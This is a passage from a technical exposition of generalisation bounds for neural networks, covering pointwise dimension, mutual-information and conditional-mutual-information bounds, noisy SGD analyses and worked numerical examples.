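A bound that depends on the activations would have to ignore the part of a matrix that acts on unused directions. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, obtain one by replacing the covering number with a quantity that differs from one function to the next. Fix a prior π over the functions before seeing the data, and take the ball of radius ε around the trained function f. The *pointwise dimension* of f is the logarithm of one over the share of the prior inside this ball. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most a constant times

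ε + √( ln(1/π(ball)) / n )

plus a term for the confidence level, for whichever ε makes the sum smallest. This extends the bound with ln(1/P(h)), which charges each function for its own prior probability and so fails when every single function has probability zero.

With a prior over weights, the complexity term is smaller for functions that many weight settings can approximate. For example, consider predictors that multiply an input between 0 and 1 by w₁w₂, where both weights lie between −1 and 1. A smallest cover of radius 0.01 has 100 functions, so its metric entropy is 4.6 nats, whichever function training picks. Now draw both weights uniformly as the prior. About 5.6% of the draws have a product within 0.01 of zero, so the complexity term for a function with product 0 is 2.9 nats. Only about 0.1% have a product within 0.01 of 0.9, so the term for a function with product 0.9 is 6.9 nats.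 If we instead spread the prior evenly over the centres of a smallest cover, the term never exceeds the metric entropy.

Estimating the mass of the ball by drawing random weights is impractical for a network, because a dimension of d nats needs about e^d draws to hit the ball once. Li and Xu instead bound the mass by changing one layer at a time, as in the Lipschitz argument for covering weights. Their bound uses the trained network's *features*, the vectors that arrive at each layer when it processes the training inputs. A change in a layer's weights affects the outputs on those inputs only through its product with these features. If the features mostly lie in r directions, weight changes that act only on the other directions barely affect the outputs.

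Each of a layer's units then needs only r numbers to describe its weights. The prior must not depend on the data, however, so it cannot know which r directions matter. It therefore draws a random subspace first and then random weights within it, and the bound pays for hitting a subspace close to the right one. For a layer with m units and d inputs, the two costs are about mr and dr. Adding the layers gives a gap of order

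√( (1/n) × sum over layers of (m + d) × r )

up to logarithms. Here r is the *effective rank*, which counts only directions in which the features are large enough to matter at the radius ε. The formula resembles that of Ledent and colleagues, with the rank of the features in place of the rank of the weights. How strongly later layers amplify a change enters through logarithms, as long as the features are concentrated in few directions. Li and Xu call the sum, with its logarithms, the *Riemannian dimension*.

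They computed it for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096.

| Units in each of the last seven hidden layers | Test error minus training error | Parameters | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05% | 6.0 million | 64 million |
| 512 | 1.86% | 8.4 million | 53 million |
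| 2,048 | 1.60% | 35 million | 50 million |
| 4,096 | 2.10% | 115 million | 48 million |

The dimension fell at every increase in width, by a quarter overall, while the number of parameters rose nineteenfold. The measured gap did not fall steadily with width. The dimension was larger than the parameter count in every network except the widest. With 60,000 images, even a dimension of 48 million gives a bound of about 28 before constants. Li and Xu's version of Bartlett and colleagues' spectral measure was much larger, between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

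The effective ranks explain both the decline and the large values. In the network with 4,096 units, the features spanned all 2,048 directions in the first hidden layer, 59 in the third, and between 12 and 22 in the later layers. Before logarithms, the first three weight matrices account for over 90% of the total. Li and Xu also trained residual networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, the dimension fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, with a small rise at 32 layers, and the gap fell from 7.5% to 5.8%. However, the theorems cover only fully connected networks, and the dimension exceeded the parameter count at every depth. In both experiments, the dimension dropped by orders of magnitude during training, after a short initial phase.

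These figures come from the training data alone, and Li and Xu have not yet proved that they bound the gap. Their unconditional theorem uses the features of the training inputs and the average behaviour of the features on new inputs, which nobody can observe exactly. Features that have almost no component in some direction on the training images might have a large one on new images. Changing the weights in that direction would then seem to have little effect, judging by the training images, but would alter predictions on the new ones.

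The training data suffice if new inputs produce features that are not much larger than the training features in the directions the training features use, and that stay below the effective rank's cutoff in all other directions. The theorem requires this in every layer, at every radius and for every setting of the weights within the permitted ball, so checking only the trained network on held-out data would not be enough. Li and Xu leave open whether reasonable assumptions about the features imply this condition, and they suggest splitting the sample as another possible route.

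### Covering only where the optimiser goes

Training visits a tiny part of weight space, which suggests covering only that part. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds of this kind. One version covers the set of weights reached after each training step. Others replace the covering number with a measure of the path's shape, such as the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power, in the shortest tree connecting the visited points. Points that cluster together add little to this sum.

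The complication is that the region depends on the training data. Take it to be only the final network, so that its covering number is 1 and its metric entropy is 0. The bound would then reduce to Hoeffding's inequality for a function picked in advance, which is false for a trained network. The bounds therefore have the form

√( (complexity of the region + dependence of the region on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

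up to constants. In several of them the second term is the *total mutual information*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the link between data and region raises the probability of any event. If the region were independent of the data, it would be zero. A region that memorised the data could make it as large as the data's own information content, or infinite for continuous data.

Theorists can control this term for Langevin dynamics, an idealised form of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise continuously. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound is known for the commonly used optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, avoid the issue by fixing the set of possible updates before each batch arrives, but their result bounds only the sampling error of a single step, not the final network's generalisation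 gap.

A 2026 result in the survey replaces the term with an assumption that the optimiser is stable, meaning that changing J training examples changes the loss at corresponding points of the path by at most Jβ, for some small β. The expected gap is then at most β^(1/3) times a factor that depends on the path's shape. For losses between 0 and 1, that factor is at least 4. If β were 1/n, the bound for 60,000 examples would be at least 0.10, and it would shrink only as n^(−1/3). Using the bound also requires a proof that the optimiser is this stable.

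## Mutual information between the training data and the trained model

Bounds that cover only an optimiser's path still need a term for how strongly that path depends on the training data. Another approach leaves out the hypothesis class and measures only how much the trained model depends on its training examples.

In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) studied the bias that arises when an analyst uses the same data to choose a result and to measure it. In their example, she computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change and reports the strongest correlation, so the reported value tends to be too high. They bounded this bias by how much her choice depends on the noise in the data.

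### Kullback-Leibler divergence and mutual information

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence is infinite if P can produce an outcome that has probability zero under Q.

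Let S be the training set and W the trained model. Both are random, since the examples are drawn at random and training may also use random numbers. We can form an independent pair by training a model on one data set and pairing it with another data set drawn separately. The *mutual information* I(W;S) is the KL divergence of the distribution of the real pair (W, S) from the distribution of the independent pair.

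For example, suppose the data consist of a single fair bit, and the algorithm outputs that bit 90% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise. The two combinations in which data and output match have probability 0.45 each, and the two in which they differ have probability 0.05 each. If the output were independent of the data, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is about 0.37 nats. It would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for an algorithm that always copied the bit, and zero for one that ignored the data.

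### Comparing the real pair with an independent pair

The training error is a function of a model and a data set. For the real pair, it is usually lower than the true error because training fits the model to those examples. For the independent pair, the data played no part in training the model, so the average of the same function is the average true error. The expected generalisation gap is therefore the difference between the function's averages under the two distributions.

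Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound this difference with the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function F whose exponential has a finite average under Q,

D(P‖Q) ≥ (average of F under P) − ln(average of e^F under Q)

The proof is to multiply each probability in Q by e^F and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The divergence of P from this new distribution equals the left side minus the right side, and a divergence is never negative.

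Let P be the real pair and Q the independent pair, and take F to be λ times the model's true error minus its training error, for some positive λ. Under P, the average of F is λg, where g is the expected gap. Under Q, fix the model first. Its training error is an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1, centred on its true error, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of e^F to e^(λ²/8n). This holds for every model, so it also holds for the independent pair as a whole. We get

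I(W;S) ≥ λg − λ²/(8n)

The right side is largest at λ = 4ng, where it equals 2ng². Therefore

g ≤ √( I(W;S) / 2n )

Xu and Raginsky also cover unbounded losses, provided their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. PAC-Bayes bounds use the same inequality but replace the average distribution of trained models with a prior we choose.

The formula looks like the bound for a finite class, with I(W;S) in place of ln|H|, but the proof needs no union bound. With 60,000 training images, the bound is vacuous above 120,000 nats. It guarantees an expected gap of 0.05 only if the network carries at most 300 nats about its training set, and a gap of 0.01 only if it carries at most 12. Researchers disagree about whether a network can learn accurately while carrying so little information.

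The bound is fairly tight in the coin example from the background section, where we toss 1,024 fair coins ten times each and pick the one with the most heads. The choice carries at most ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, of information about the tosses, so with n = 10 the bound on the overestimate is 0.59, while the true average is 0.46. Russo and Zou show that for the largest of many independent Gaussian estimates, the bound approaches the exact value as the number of estimates grows. They also show how randomness in the selection helps. If all 2,000 of the analyst's results were independent Gaussian noise, choosing at random among the top 100 instead of taking the largest would cut the information from 7.6 to 3.0 nats and the bound on the bias by more than a third.

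The bound on g is weaker than the earlier guarantees in that it limits only the average gap over training sets, so the gap can still be large for an unlucky sample. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version that holds with a chosen confidence, in which the mutual information is divided by the allowed probability of failure. With 100 nats of mutual information and 60,000 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.029, but the limit that holds with 95% confidence is 0.26.

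### Counting stored bits again

The *entropy* of W is the average of ln(1/P(W)), which measures how uncertain we are about the trained model before seeing it. Knowing the training data cannot remove more uncertainty than this, so I(W;S) is at most the entropy of W, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible models. With 32 bits per weight, the example network has an entropy of at most 39.8 million nats, and the generalisation bound is again about 18.

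The mutual information can be much smaller than the number of bits used to store the weights. An algorithm that always outputs the same network has zero mutual information with its data, however large the network is. If an algorithm uses the data only to choose between two fixed networks, the mutual information is at most ln 2, and the expected generalisation gap with 60,000 training images is at most 0.0024. But ordinary training uses the data to set every weight. If it also uses no randomness, S determines W, so the mutual information equals the entropy of W.

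Real-valued weights need rounding before such a count is possible. Xu and Raginsky round them to the nearest point of a cover of radius 1/√n. For weight vectors of length at most B, this gives

g ≤ √( p ln(2B√(pn)) / 2n )

where g now refers to the rounded network. For the example network, with B set to its length at initialisation, about 63, the bound is 16. The formula √(I(W;S)/2n) is dimension-free, but limiting I(W;S) in this way brings back the parameter count.

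Xu and Raginsky also describe an algorithm that keeps the mutual information small. The *Gibbs algorithm* picks a model at random, with probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−β × training error). This distribution minimises the average training error plus 1/β times the KL divergence from the prior. The expected gap is at most β/(2n) for a network of any size. With β = 12,000 and n = 60,000 images, the bound is 0.1.

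The parameter count then affects how well the algorithm fits. Xu and Raginsky bound the expected true error by the best model's true error, plus β/(2n), plus ln(1/prior probability of the best model)/β. With a uniform prior over the stored settings of the example network, the last term is about 3,300. The algorithm has a small generalisation gap, but this bound does not imply that it learns anything.

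### Estimating a Gaussian mean

For algorithms with real-valued outputs, I(W;S) can be infinite even when the gap is small. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, illustrate this by estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Each coordinate has variance v, the estimate W is the average of the n examples, and the loss is the squared distance between W and an example. The expected gap is 2vd/n, which is 0.02 for v = 1, d = 10 and n = 1,000. But the data determine W to infinitely many digits, so I(W;S) is infinite.

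Adding randomness to an algorithm does not always make the mutual information finite. In another of their examples, the model is a direction in the plane, and the algorithm picks the one that best fits the data. Suppose it instead outputs a uniformly random direction 95% of the time and the best-fitting one otherwise. The expected gap falls by a factor of 20, but the mutual information is still infinite because the algorithm outputs the exact best-fitting direction 5% of the time. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace such failures to the KL divergence, which depends only on ratios of densities and not on how close two models are, so two weights that differ by a billionth count as entirely different outcomes. They therefore also study bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability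 has to move to turn one distribution into another.

Bu and colleagues solve the problem for the Gaussian mean by applying the argument to one example at a time. They compare the pair of W and the i-th example Zᵢ with an independent pair, and then average over the examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

g ≤ (1/n) × sum over i of √( I(W;Zᵢ) / 2 )

This bound is never worse than the original. The examples are independent, so the values I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S), and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

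In the Gaussian case, I(W;Zᵢ) is finite because the other n − 1 examples act as noise that hides Zᵢ. Before we know Zᵢ, each coordinate of W has variance v/n. Once we know it, the variance that remains is v(n−1)/n². The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so each coordinate carries half the logarithm of the ratio n/(n−1), and all d coordinates together carry

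I(W;Zᵢ) = (d/2) ln( n/(n−1) )

which is close to d/(2n). The dimension is back in the value. Bu and colleagues' bound on the gap is about vd√(2/n), whereas the true gap is 2vd/n. At 60,000 examples the bound is about 170 times too large.

Both expressions grow with d partly because squared distance adds up over the coordinates. A loss between 0 and 1 removes this effect. With the same information per example, the bound is then about ½√(d/n), the same dependence as in parameter counting. It is 2.7 when there are as many coordinates as the example network has weights. A later variant assumes a known pool of candidate examples and measures only how well the model reveals which ones it was trained on. This variant is finite for every algorithm.

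### Adding noise during training

Adding Gaussian noise to the weights hides their exact values and makes the mutual information finite. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train networks, repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does the same but adds Gaussian noise at every step.

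The effect of the noise is easy to calculate. Two Gaussians with variance σ² in every coordinate and centres a distance a apart have KL divergence a²/(2σ²). If no gradient is longer than G and the step size is η, the data can shift the centre of a step by at most ηG, so one step reveals at most η²G²/(2σ²) nats. The information from T steps adds up to at most T times this amount, and the expected gap for a loss between 0 and 1 is at most

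(ηG/2σ) × √(T/n)

Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh published this bound in 2018, in a form that lets the step size and the noise vary.

The bound contains no parameter count, but training adds noise to every weight. Suppose we train the example network for ten passes through the data in batches of 100, which takes 6,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and gradients clipped to length 1. A bound of 0.1 requires σ of about 0.016. Unless later steps correct it, the noise on each weight builds up to about 1.2, while the initial weights have a typical size of 0.045. Even a bound of 1 needs noise that builds up to 0.12, so the network would have to work despite random changes to all 1.8 million weights that are typically larger than their initial values.

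Bu and colleagues tighten this bound by treating each example separately, since an example only affects the steps that use it. With shrinking step sizes and a matching noise schedule, their bound is smaller by a factor of order √(ln n), which makes it about a quarter smaller for 60,000 examples and ten passes. They also note that practitioners typically use much less noise, with a variance inversely proportional to n, and that the bound then does not shrink as n grows.

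### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtain a bound for plain SGD by adding the noise only in the analysis. Alongside the real path of the weights, they define a virtual path that takes the same steps plus Gaussian noise. The gradients always come from the real weights, so training is unchanged. The mutual information bounds the gap at the noisy endpoint, and an extra term accounts for removing the noise. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

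√( (1/n) × sum over steps of (η²/σ²) × (V + Γ) ) + Δ

V is the gradient variance, the average squared distance between the gradient on the batch and the gradient of the expected loss on new data. Γ is the gradient sensitivity, or how much the gradient on new data changes when we add the noise accumulated so far to the weights. Δ is the output sensitivity, the difference between how much the loss changes on the training set and on new data when we add all the noise to the final weights.

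Larger σ makes the first term smaller, mainly by reducing the contribution of V, but usually increases Δ. The bound holds for every noise schedule that does not depend on the data, so we can consider the one that gives the smallest value. With SGLD, by contrast, we have to choose the noise before training, and it affects the training error. Neu and colleagues' bound also gives some support to the idea that networks generalise better when the loss is flat around the final weights, since Δ is then small.

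The bound still depends on the dimension p through the sensitivities Γ and Δ. If the gradient changes by at most μ times the distance the weights move, the limits on Γ and Δ are both proportional to p. Neu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest reducing it by shaping the noise to fit the loss, with more noise in flat directions. Their guaranteed rates are also slow. For a single pass with small batches, their bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), but only with very short steps of order 1/n. With the classic step size of 1/√n, it does not shrink at all.

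The bound also improves with larger batches because V falls, but models trained with larger batches often generalise worse in practice. Neu and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD finds solutions that generalise well.

One improvement is to let the virtual noise adapt during training, for example by using past gradients to decide which weights get more of it. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) allows the noise at each step to depend on everything that happened before that step. But past gradients depend on the training data, so the shape of the noise can itself reveal information about the data. The proof compares each noisy step with a reference step that has no access to the data, and adds the KL divergence between the two noise distributions to the information.

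The penalty for a mismatch between the actual and reference noise shapes is zero if the actual shape can be computed from the virtual path alone, or if it depends only on randomness unrelated to the data. Otherwise, the penalty can be large. If the actual variance is 10% above the reference variance in every coordinate, each step adds about 0.0023 nats per weight. For the example network, that is 4,200 nats per step, enough to make the bound vacuous after 29 steps. A useful adaptive scheme would therefore have to predict nearly all the variances very accurately without the data. Partohaghighi's theorem also does not cover noise that depends on the current batch, or optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the actual steps. The numerical quantities the paper proposes are diagnostics, not certified bounds.

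### Why nobody can simply measure the information

One could avoid these worst-case limits by estimating the mutual information from repeated training runs. Bu and colleagues did this for a linear classifier with two weights, trained by logistic regression. They drew 5,000 independent training sets, trained a classifier on each, and estimated I(W;Zᵢ) from the 5,000 pairs of weights and examples. The resulting bound fell with n in much the same way as the true gap.

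This approach does not scale to networks. Bu and colleagues quote a limit on their estimator's error that falls as N^(−2/(a+b)), where N is the number of training runs and a and b are the dimensions of the weights and of one example. In their experiment a + b is 5, so halving the limit takes about 6 times as many runs. For a linear classifier with 100 weights, it takes about 10³⁰ times as many. Estimating I(W;S) is harder still, because S contains all n examples.

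Each run also needs its own training set, and anyone with that much data could measure the gap directly with a test set. An estimate that comes out too low also gives a false guarantee. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that estimation from finite data runs into statistical limits when the true value is large, for example hundreds of bits. A bound of 0.05 with 60,000 images already allows about 430 bits.

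### Training in a random subspace

Nadjahi and colleagues reduce the dimension of the problem by restricting training to a random subspace. Before training, they draw a k-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. Training then adjusts only k numbers, W′, and a fixed random matrix maps them to the p weights. They cite a 2018 study by Chunyuan Li and colleagues, which found that networks often perform nearly as well when k is a hundredth of p.

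The random subspace does not depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about them. Nadjahi and colleagues apply the bound separately for each subspace and then average over subspaces. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the average over subspaces of

√( I(W′;S) / 2n )

where the information is calculated with the subspace known. They prove that this is never larger than the bound computed from the full weights. It also needs estimates only for the k numbers instead of all p weights.

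If k is a hundredth of p, the example network has about 18,000 trainable numbers. At 32 bits each, the bound is 1.8, compared with 18 for the full network. At 8 bits it is 0.91, and at 4 bits 0.64, if the network still fits the training set at that precision. The bound still grows as √k, but it is informative when k is small enough.

Nadjahi and colleagues extend the method to networks whose weights lie only near the subspace. The bound then includes an extra term for how much the loss can change when the weights move onto the subspace, and a penalty during training keeps them close to it. With these methods they computed non-vacuous bounds for several networks, which they say was not previously possible with bounds based on the information between the data and the weights. They acknowledge that some other approaches give tighter bounds, especially those that use additional data.

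If the subspace were chosen using the data, the bound would also have to count the information in that choice. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) makes this point about pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero. The paper studies how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level allows without memorisation. Its theorem replaces the number of parameters with the number of nonzero weights plus the mutual information between the data and the choice of which weights to keep, up to logarithmic factors. If we train the example network and then keep only 5% of its weights, about 90,000 remain. The choice of which ones to keep can carry up to 514,000 bits about the training set, nearly six times the number of remaining weights.

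## Conditional mutual information: guessing which examples were used

Plain mutual information can be infinite even when the generalisation gap is small, as in the estimate of a Gaussian mean. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by imagining an observer who already knows a list of candidate examples. The observer can then learn from the model only which candidates were in the training set.

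### Pairs and hidden coins

Suppose we draw n pairs of examples, all independently from the same distribution. For each pair, we toss a fair coin to decide which example goes into the training set, then we train a model W on the n chosen examples. U denotes the n coin tosses. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is the mutual information between W and U given the pairs, averaged over draws of the pairs. The unchosen examples, called ghost examples, exist only in the analysis and play the same part as the second sample in the proof of Bartlett's margin theorem.

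The n coins have an entropy of n ln 2, so the CMI is at most n ln 2 for any algorithm. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data, and n ln 2 if the algorithm outputs its whole training set. An algorithm that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k ln 2, even if each example is a real number with infinitely many digits.

The bound follows from the same inequality that Xu and Raginsky used. Fix the pairs, and in each pair subtract the model's loss on the training example from its loss on the ghost example. The ghost examples are new to the model, so the average difference is the expected gap g. Now compare the real coins with fresh coins that have nothing to do with the model. With fresh coins, each difference lies between −1 and 1 and is equally likely to have either sign. Hoeffding's lemma then gives, for any positive λ,

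CMI ≥ λg − λ²/(2n)

The right side is largest at λ = ng, and therefore

g ≤ √( 2 CMI / n )

The CMI is never larger than I(W;S), the mutual information between the model and its training set S, because I(W;S) is the sum of the CMI and the information that W carries about the pairs. But the CMI bound multiplies the information by 2/n under the square root, while Xu and Raginsky's bound multiplies it by 1/(2n), so the CMI bound is smaller only if the CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S).

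### What the ceiling achieves

Since the CMI is at most n ln 2, the bound is at most √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. This is smaller than the 18 that counting stored bits gave for the example network, but it is still vacuous, and a network that memorised every image would get the same value. The bound falls below 1 only when the CMI is under n/2 nats, about 72% of its maximum.

With 60,000 training images, a bound of 0.05 requires a CMI of at most 75 nats. An observer who can tell the training image from the ghost only 52.5% of the time, independently for each pair, already has about that much information. Noticeably higher accuracy would push the bound above 0.05.

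Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a better bound for models that make no training errors. Their expected true error is at most

CMI / (n ln 2)

which never exceeds 1 and is below 1 as soon as the observer is uncertain about any of the coins. An error of 5% on 60,000 images now allows a CMI of 3,000 bits, or about 2,080 nats, instead of 75.

Like Xu and Raginsky's bound, these bounds apply only to averages over training sets. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the average squared gap, which gives a weak guarantee at a chosen confidence level. With a CMI of 75 nats, the gap is below 0.27 with 95% confidence. They regard this weakness as inherent. An algorithm that overfits completely with probability p and otherwise outputs a fixed function has a CMI of about pn, so a small CMI cannot rule out a small chance of severe overfitting.

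### Compression, VC dimension and privacy

Several older guarantees also imply bounds on the CMI. The simplest is *sample compression*, where the output depends on only k of the training examples. There are at most (2n)^k ways to pick those k from the 2n candidates, so the CMI is at most k ln(2n). For example, if a learner outputs the shortest interval containing all its positive examples, its output depends only on the two outermost ones.

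A class with VC dimension d can label the 2n candidates in at most e²n^d ways. If the learner always outputs the same function for the same labelling, it has at most that many possible outputs, so the CMI is at most d ln n + 2. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every such class has a learner with this property that also minimises the training error.

Plain mutual information cannot give such a result. The functions that output 1 above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, yet for any learner that outputs a threshold fitting its training data, I(W;S) grows without limit under some distribution as the number of possible inputs grows. But the CMI is below 2 bits for any n if the learner puts the threshold at its smallest positive example. The smallest positive candidate is in the training set half the time. If it isn't, the next one is in it at least half the time, and so on. The output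 is therefore about as uncertain as the number of tosses until a coin lands heads.

An algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Its CMI is then at most ε²n/2, which gives a gap of at most ε. CMI has no advantage here, since I(W;S) has the same limit and Xu and Raginsky's formula gives a gap of at most ε/2. CMI is more useful under a weaker condition, *total-variation stability*, where changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ. The CMI is then at most δn, while I(W;S) can be infinite. For example, Bu and colleagues' algorithm, which outputs the best-fitting direction 5% of the time and a random one otherwise, has δ of at most 0.05.

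| Property of the algorithm | Limit on the CMI, in nats | Example | Bound on the gap at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output depends on k examples | k ln(2n) | k = 2 | 0.028 |
| VC dimension d, consistent choice of function | d ln n + 2 | d = 2 | 0.028 |
| ε-differential privacy | ε²n/2 | ε = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total-variation stability δ | δn | δ = 0.05 | 0.32 |

The last figure is loose. A direction chosen at random has no generalisation gap on average, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the true expected gap in Bu and colleagues' example is at most 0.05.

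These results don't directly help with the example network. Its VC dimension d may be in the tens of millions, which puts d ln n far above n ln 2, so the only bound left is the ceiling of n ln 2.

The CMI can also shrink as the number of examples grows. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 20 bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong set of positions still fits is below one in a million. The learner therefore nearly always outputs the correct function, whichever strings it saw, and its CMI is under 0.00003 nats.

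### From weights to loss differences

The VC result can fail without its condition on the learner. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a learner that chooses a threshold fitting the training data and encodes the whole data set in the threshold's low-order digits. This learner's CMI is nearly maximal, although those digits barely affect any prediction.

Ordinary networks have the same problem. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that if training uses no randomness, each choice of training examples most likely produces different weights. The weights then determine all the coins, so the bound is 1.18 whatever the true gap. Randomness in training may not help much, because an observer with the weights can also compute gradients, which make training examples easier to recognise.

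They therefore let the observer see only the model's predictions on the 2n candidates. By the *data-processing inequality*, anything we compute from the weights without looking at the coins again carries at most as much information about the coins as the weights do, so this change cannot increase the information. Information in weights that do not affect the predictions no longer counts.

The observer can also look at one pair at a time. The bound becomes

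g ≤ average over pairs of √( 2 I(predictions on the pair; its coin) )

where the observer knows the candidates. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the bound never gets looser when the observer looks at fewer pairs at once, so one is the best choice.

This removes the parameter count from the calculation. With ten categories, two predictions have 100 possible combinations and the coin has two outcomes, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. A larger network can still have a larger bound if it memorises more in a way that affects its predictions on the candidates. The method also works for algorithms without weights, such as one that stores the training set and looks up the nearest example. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the bound closely follows the gap for a network with 3 million parameters and 4,000 training examples.

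The predictions can be reduced further. Hellström and Durisi, in 2022, used only the two losses in each pair, a version of an idea that Steinke and Zakynthinou had already introduced. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, used only the difference between the two losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the 100 combinations of predictions become four combinations of losses and then three possible differences: −1, 0 and 1. Each step is a calculation on the result of the one before, so by data processing

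information in the weights ≥ predictions ≥ losses ≥ loss differences

However, a bound based on the information in the loss differences is less general. It limits the generalisation gap only for the loss used to compute those differences, whereas a bound based on the information in the weights applies to every loss function with values between 0 and 1.

Wang and Mao also show that the bound still holds when the observer does not know the candidates. The coins are independent of the candidates, so hiding the candidates can only reduce the information. For a model with no training errors and a loss of 0 or 1, the bound becomes an equality, and the expected true error equals the average information per pair, in bits.

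Their work also connects the coins to Rademacher complexity. The expected gap is twice the average correlation between the trained model's losses on the first example of each pair and random signs given by the coins. Rademacher complexity measures the worst case of this correlation by replacing the trained model with whichever function in the class matches the signs best.

### A case with two pairs

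A small example shows how much each step saves. The inputs are numbers, labelled 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example. The two pairs are (−3, −1) and (2, 6), and the two coins have four equally likely outcomes.

| Training examples | Threshold | Ghost examples it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 0.5 | none |
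| −1 and 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −3 and 2 | −0.5 | none |
| −3 and 6 | 1.5 | none |

The training error is always zero. In one case out of four, the predictor gets one of the two ghost examples wrong, so the expected gap is 1/8, or 0.125.

The four thresholds are all different, so an observer who sees the threshold learns both coin flips, the maximum of 2 bits. An observer who sees only the predictions can tell the second row from the others, which gives 0.81 bits. If the observer looks at one pair at a time, the pair (−3, −1) gives 0 bits because the learner always labels it correctly. The pair (2, 6) gives 0.31 bits, because a mistake on 2 proves that 6 was the training example, while a correct label on 2 is weak evidence that 2 was.

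Finally, suppose the observer sees the loss differences but doesn't know the numbers or their order within each pair. A difference of zero then gives no information about the coin. A nonzero difference occurs a quarter of the time and reveals the coin, so the second pair gives 0.25 bits.

| What the observer sees | Information, in bits | Square-root bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
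| The threshold | 2 | 1.18 | 1 |
| All four predictions | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Predictions, one pair at a time | 0 and 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Loss differences, candidates unknown | 0 and 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.125 |

The last entry equals the true gap, as Wang and Mao's theorem requires. With only two pairs, the threshold's CMI easily reaches its maximum. With many pairs, the threshold would depend on just two training examples, and its CMI would stay below 4 bits.

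### Pools of other sizes

The candidates need not come in pairs. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of n + m candidates, of which n go into the training set, and allows the pool to be split into equal blocks. Setting m = n with blocks of two gives the paired construction, and setting m = 1 with a single block gives the *leave-one-out* bound that two groups proposed in 2022. If there are finitely many possible models, knowing the pool no longer helps the observer in the limit as m goes to infinity, and the result is either Xu and Raginsky's bound or Bu and colleagues' bound for single examples, depending on the blocks.

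Their first example estimates the probability p that a coin lands heads by the average of n tosses, with squared error as the loss. The true gap is 2p(1−p)/n. For p = 0.4 and 1,000 tosses it is 0.00048, but the leave-one-out bound stays near 0.58 however many tosses there are. The observer knows all n + 1 tosses, so subtracting the heads counted in the average from the total shows whether the left-out toss was heads or tails. This information, I, does not shrink as n grows, and the leave-one-out bound, roughly √(I/2), does not divide it by n. The bounds for pairs and for single examples fall as 1/√n, so a larger pool gives a tighter bound in this example, though these bounds still fall more slowly than the true gap.

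For the mean of a Gaussian, Lu and colleagues found that blocks of three, with one candidate held out of each, gave a smaller bound than either pairs or Bu and colleagues' method. In a third example, where the learner chooses between two possible means, the only known-pool bound that beat Bu and colleagues' was one of the new ones, with two held-out candidates. Lu and colleagues say that finding the best pool and blocks is intractable in general.

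They also tighten the bounds by telling the observer only one candidate instead of a whole block. For the coin tosses, this makes the leave-one-out bound shrink as n grows.

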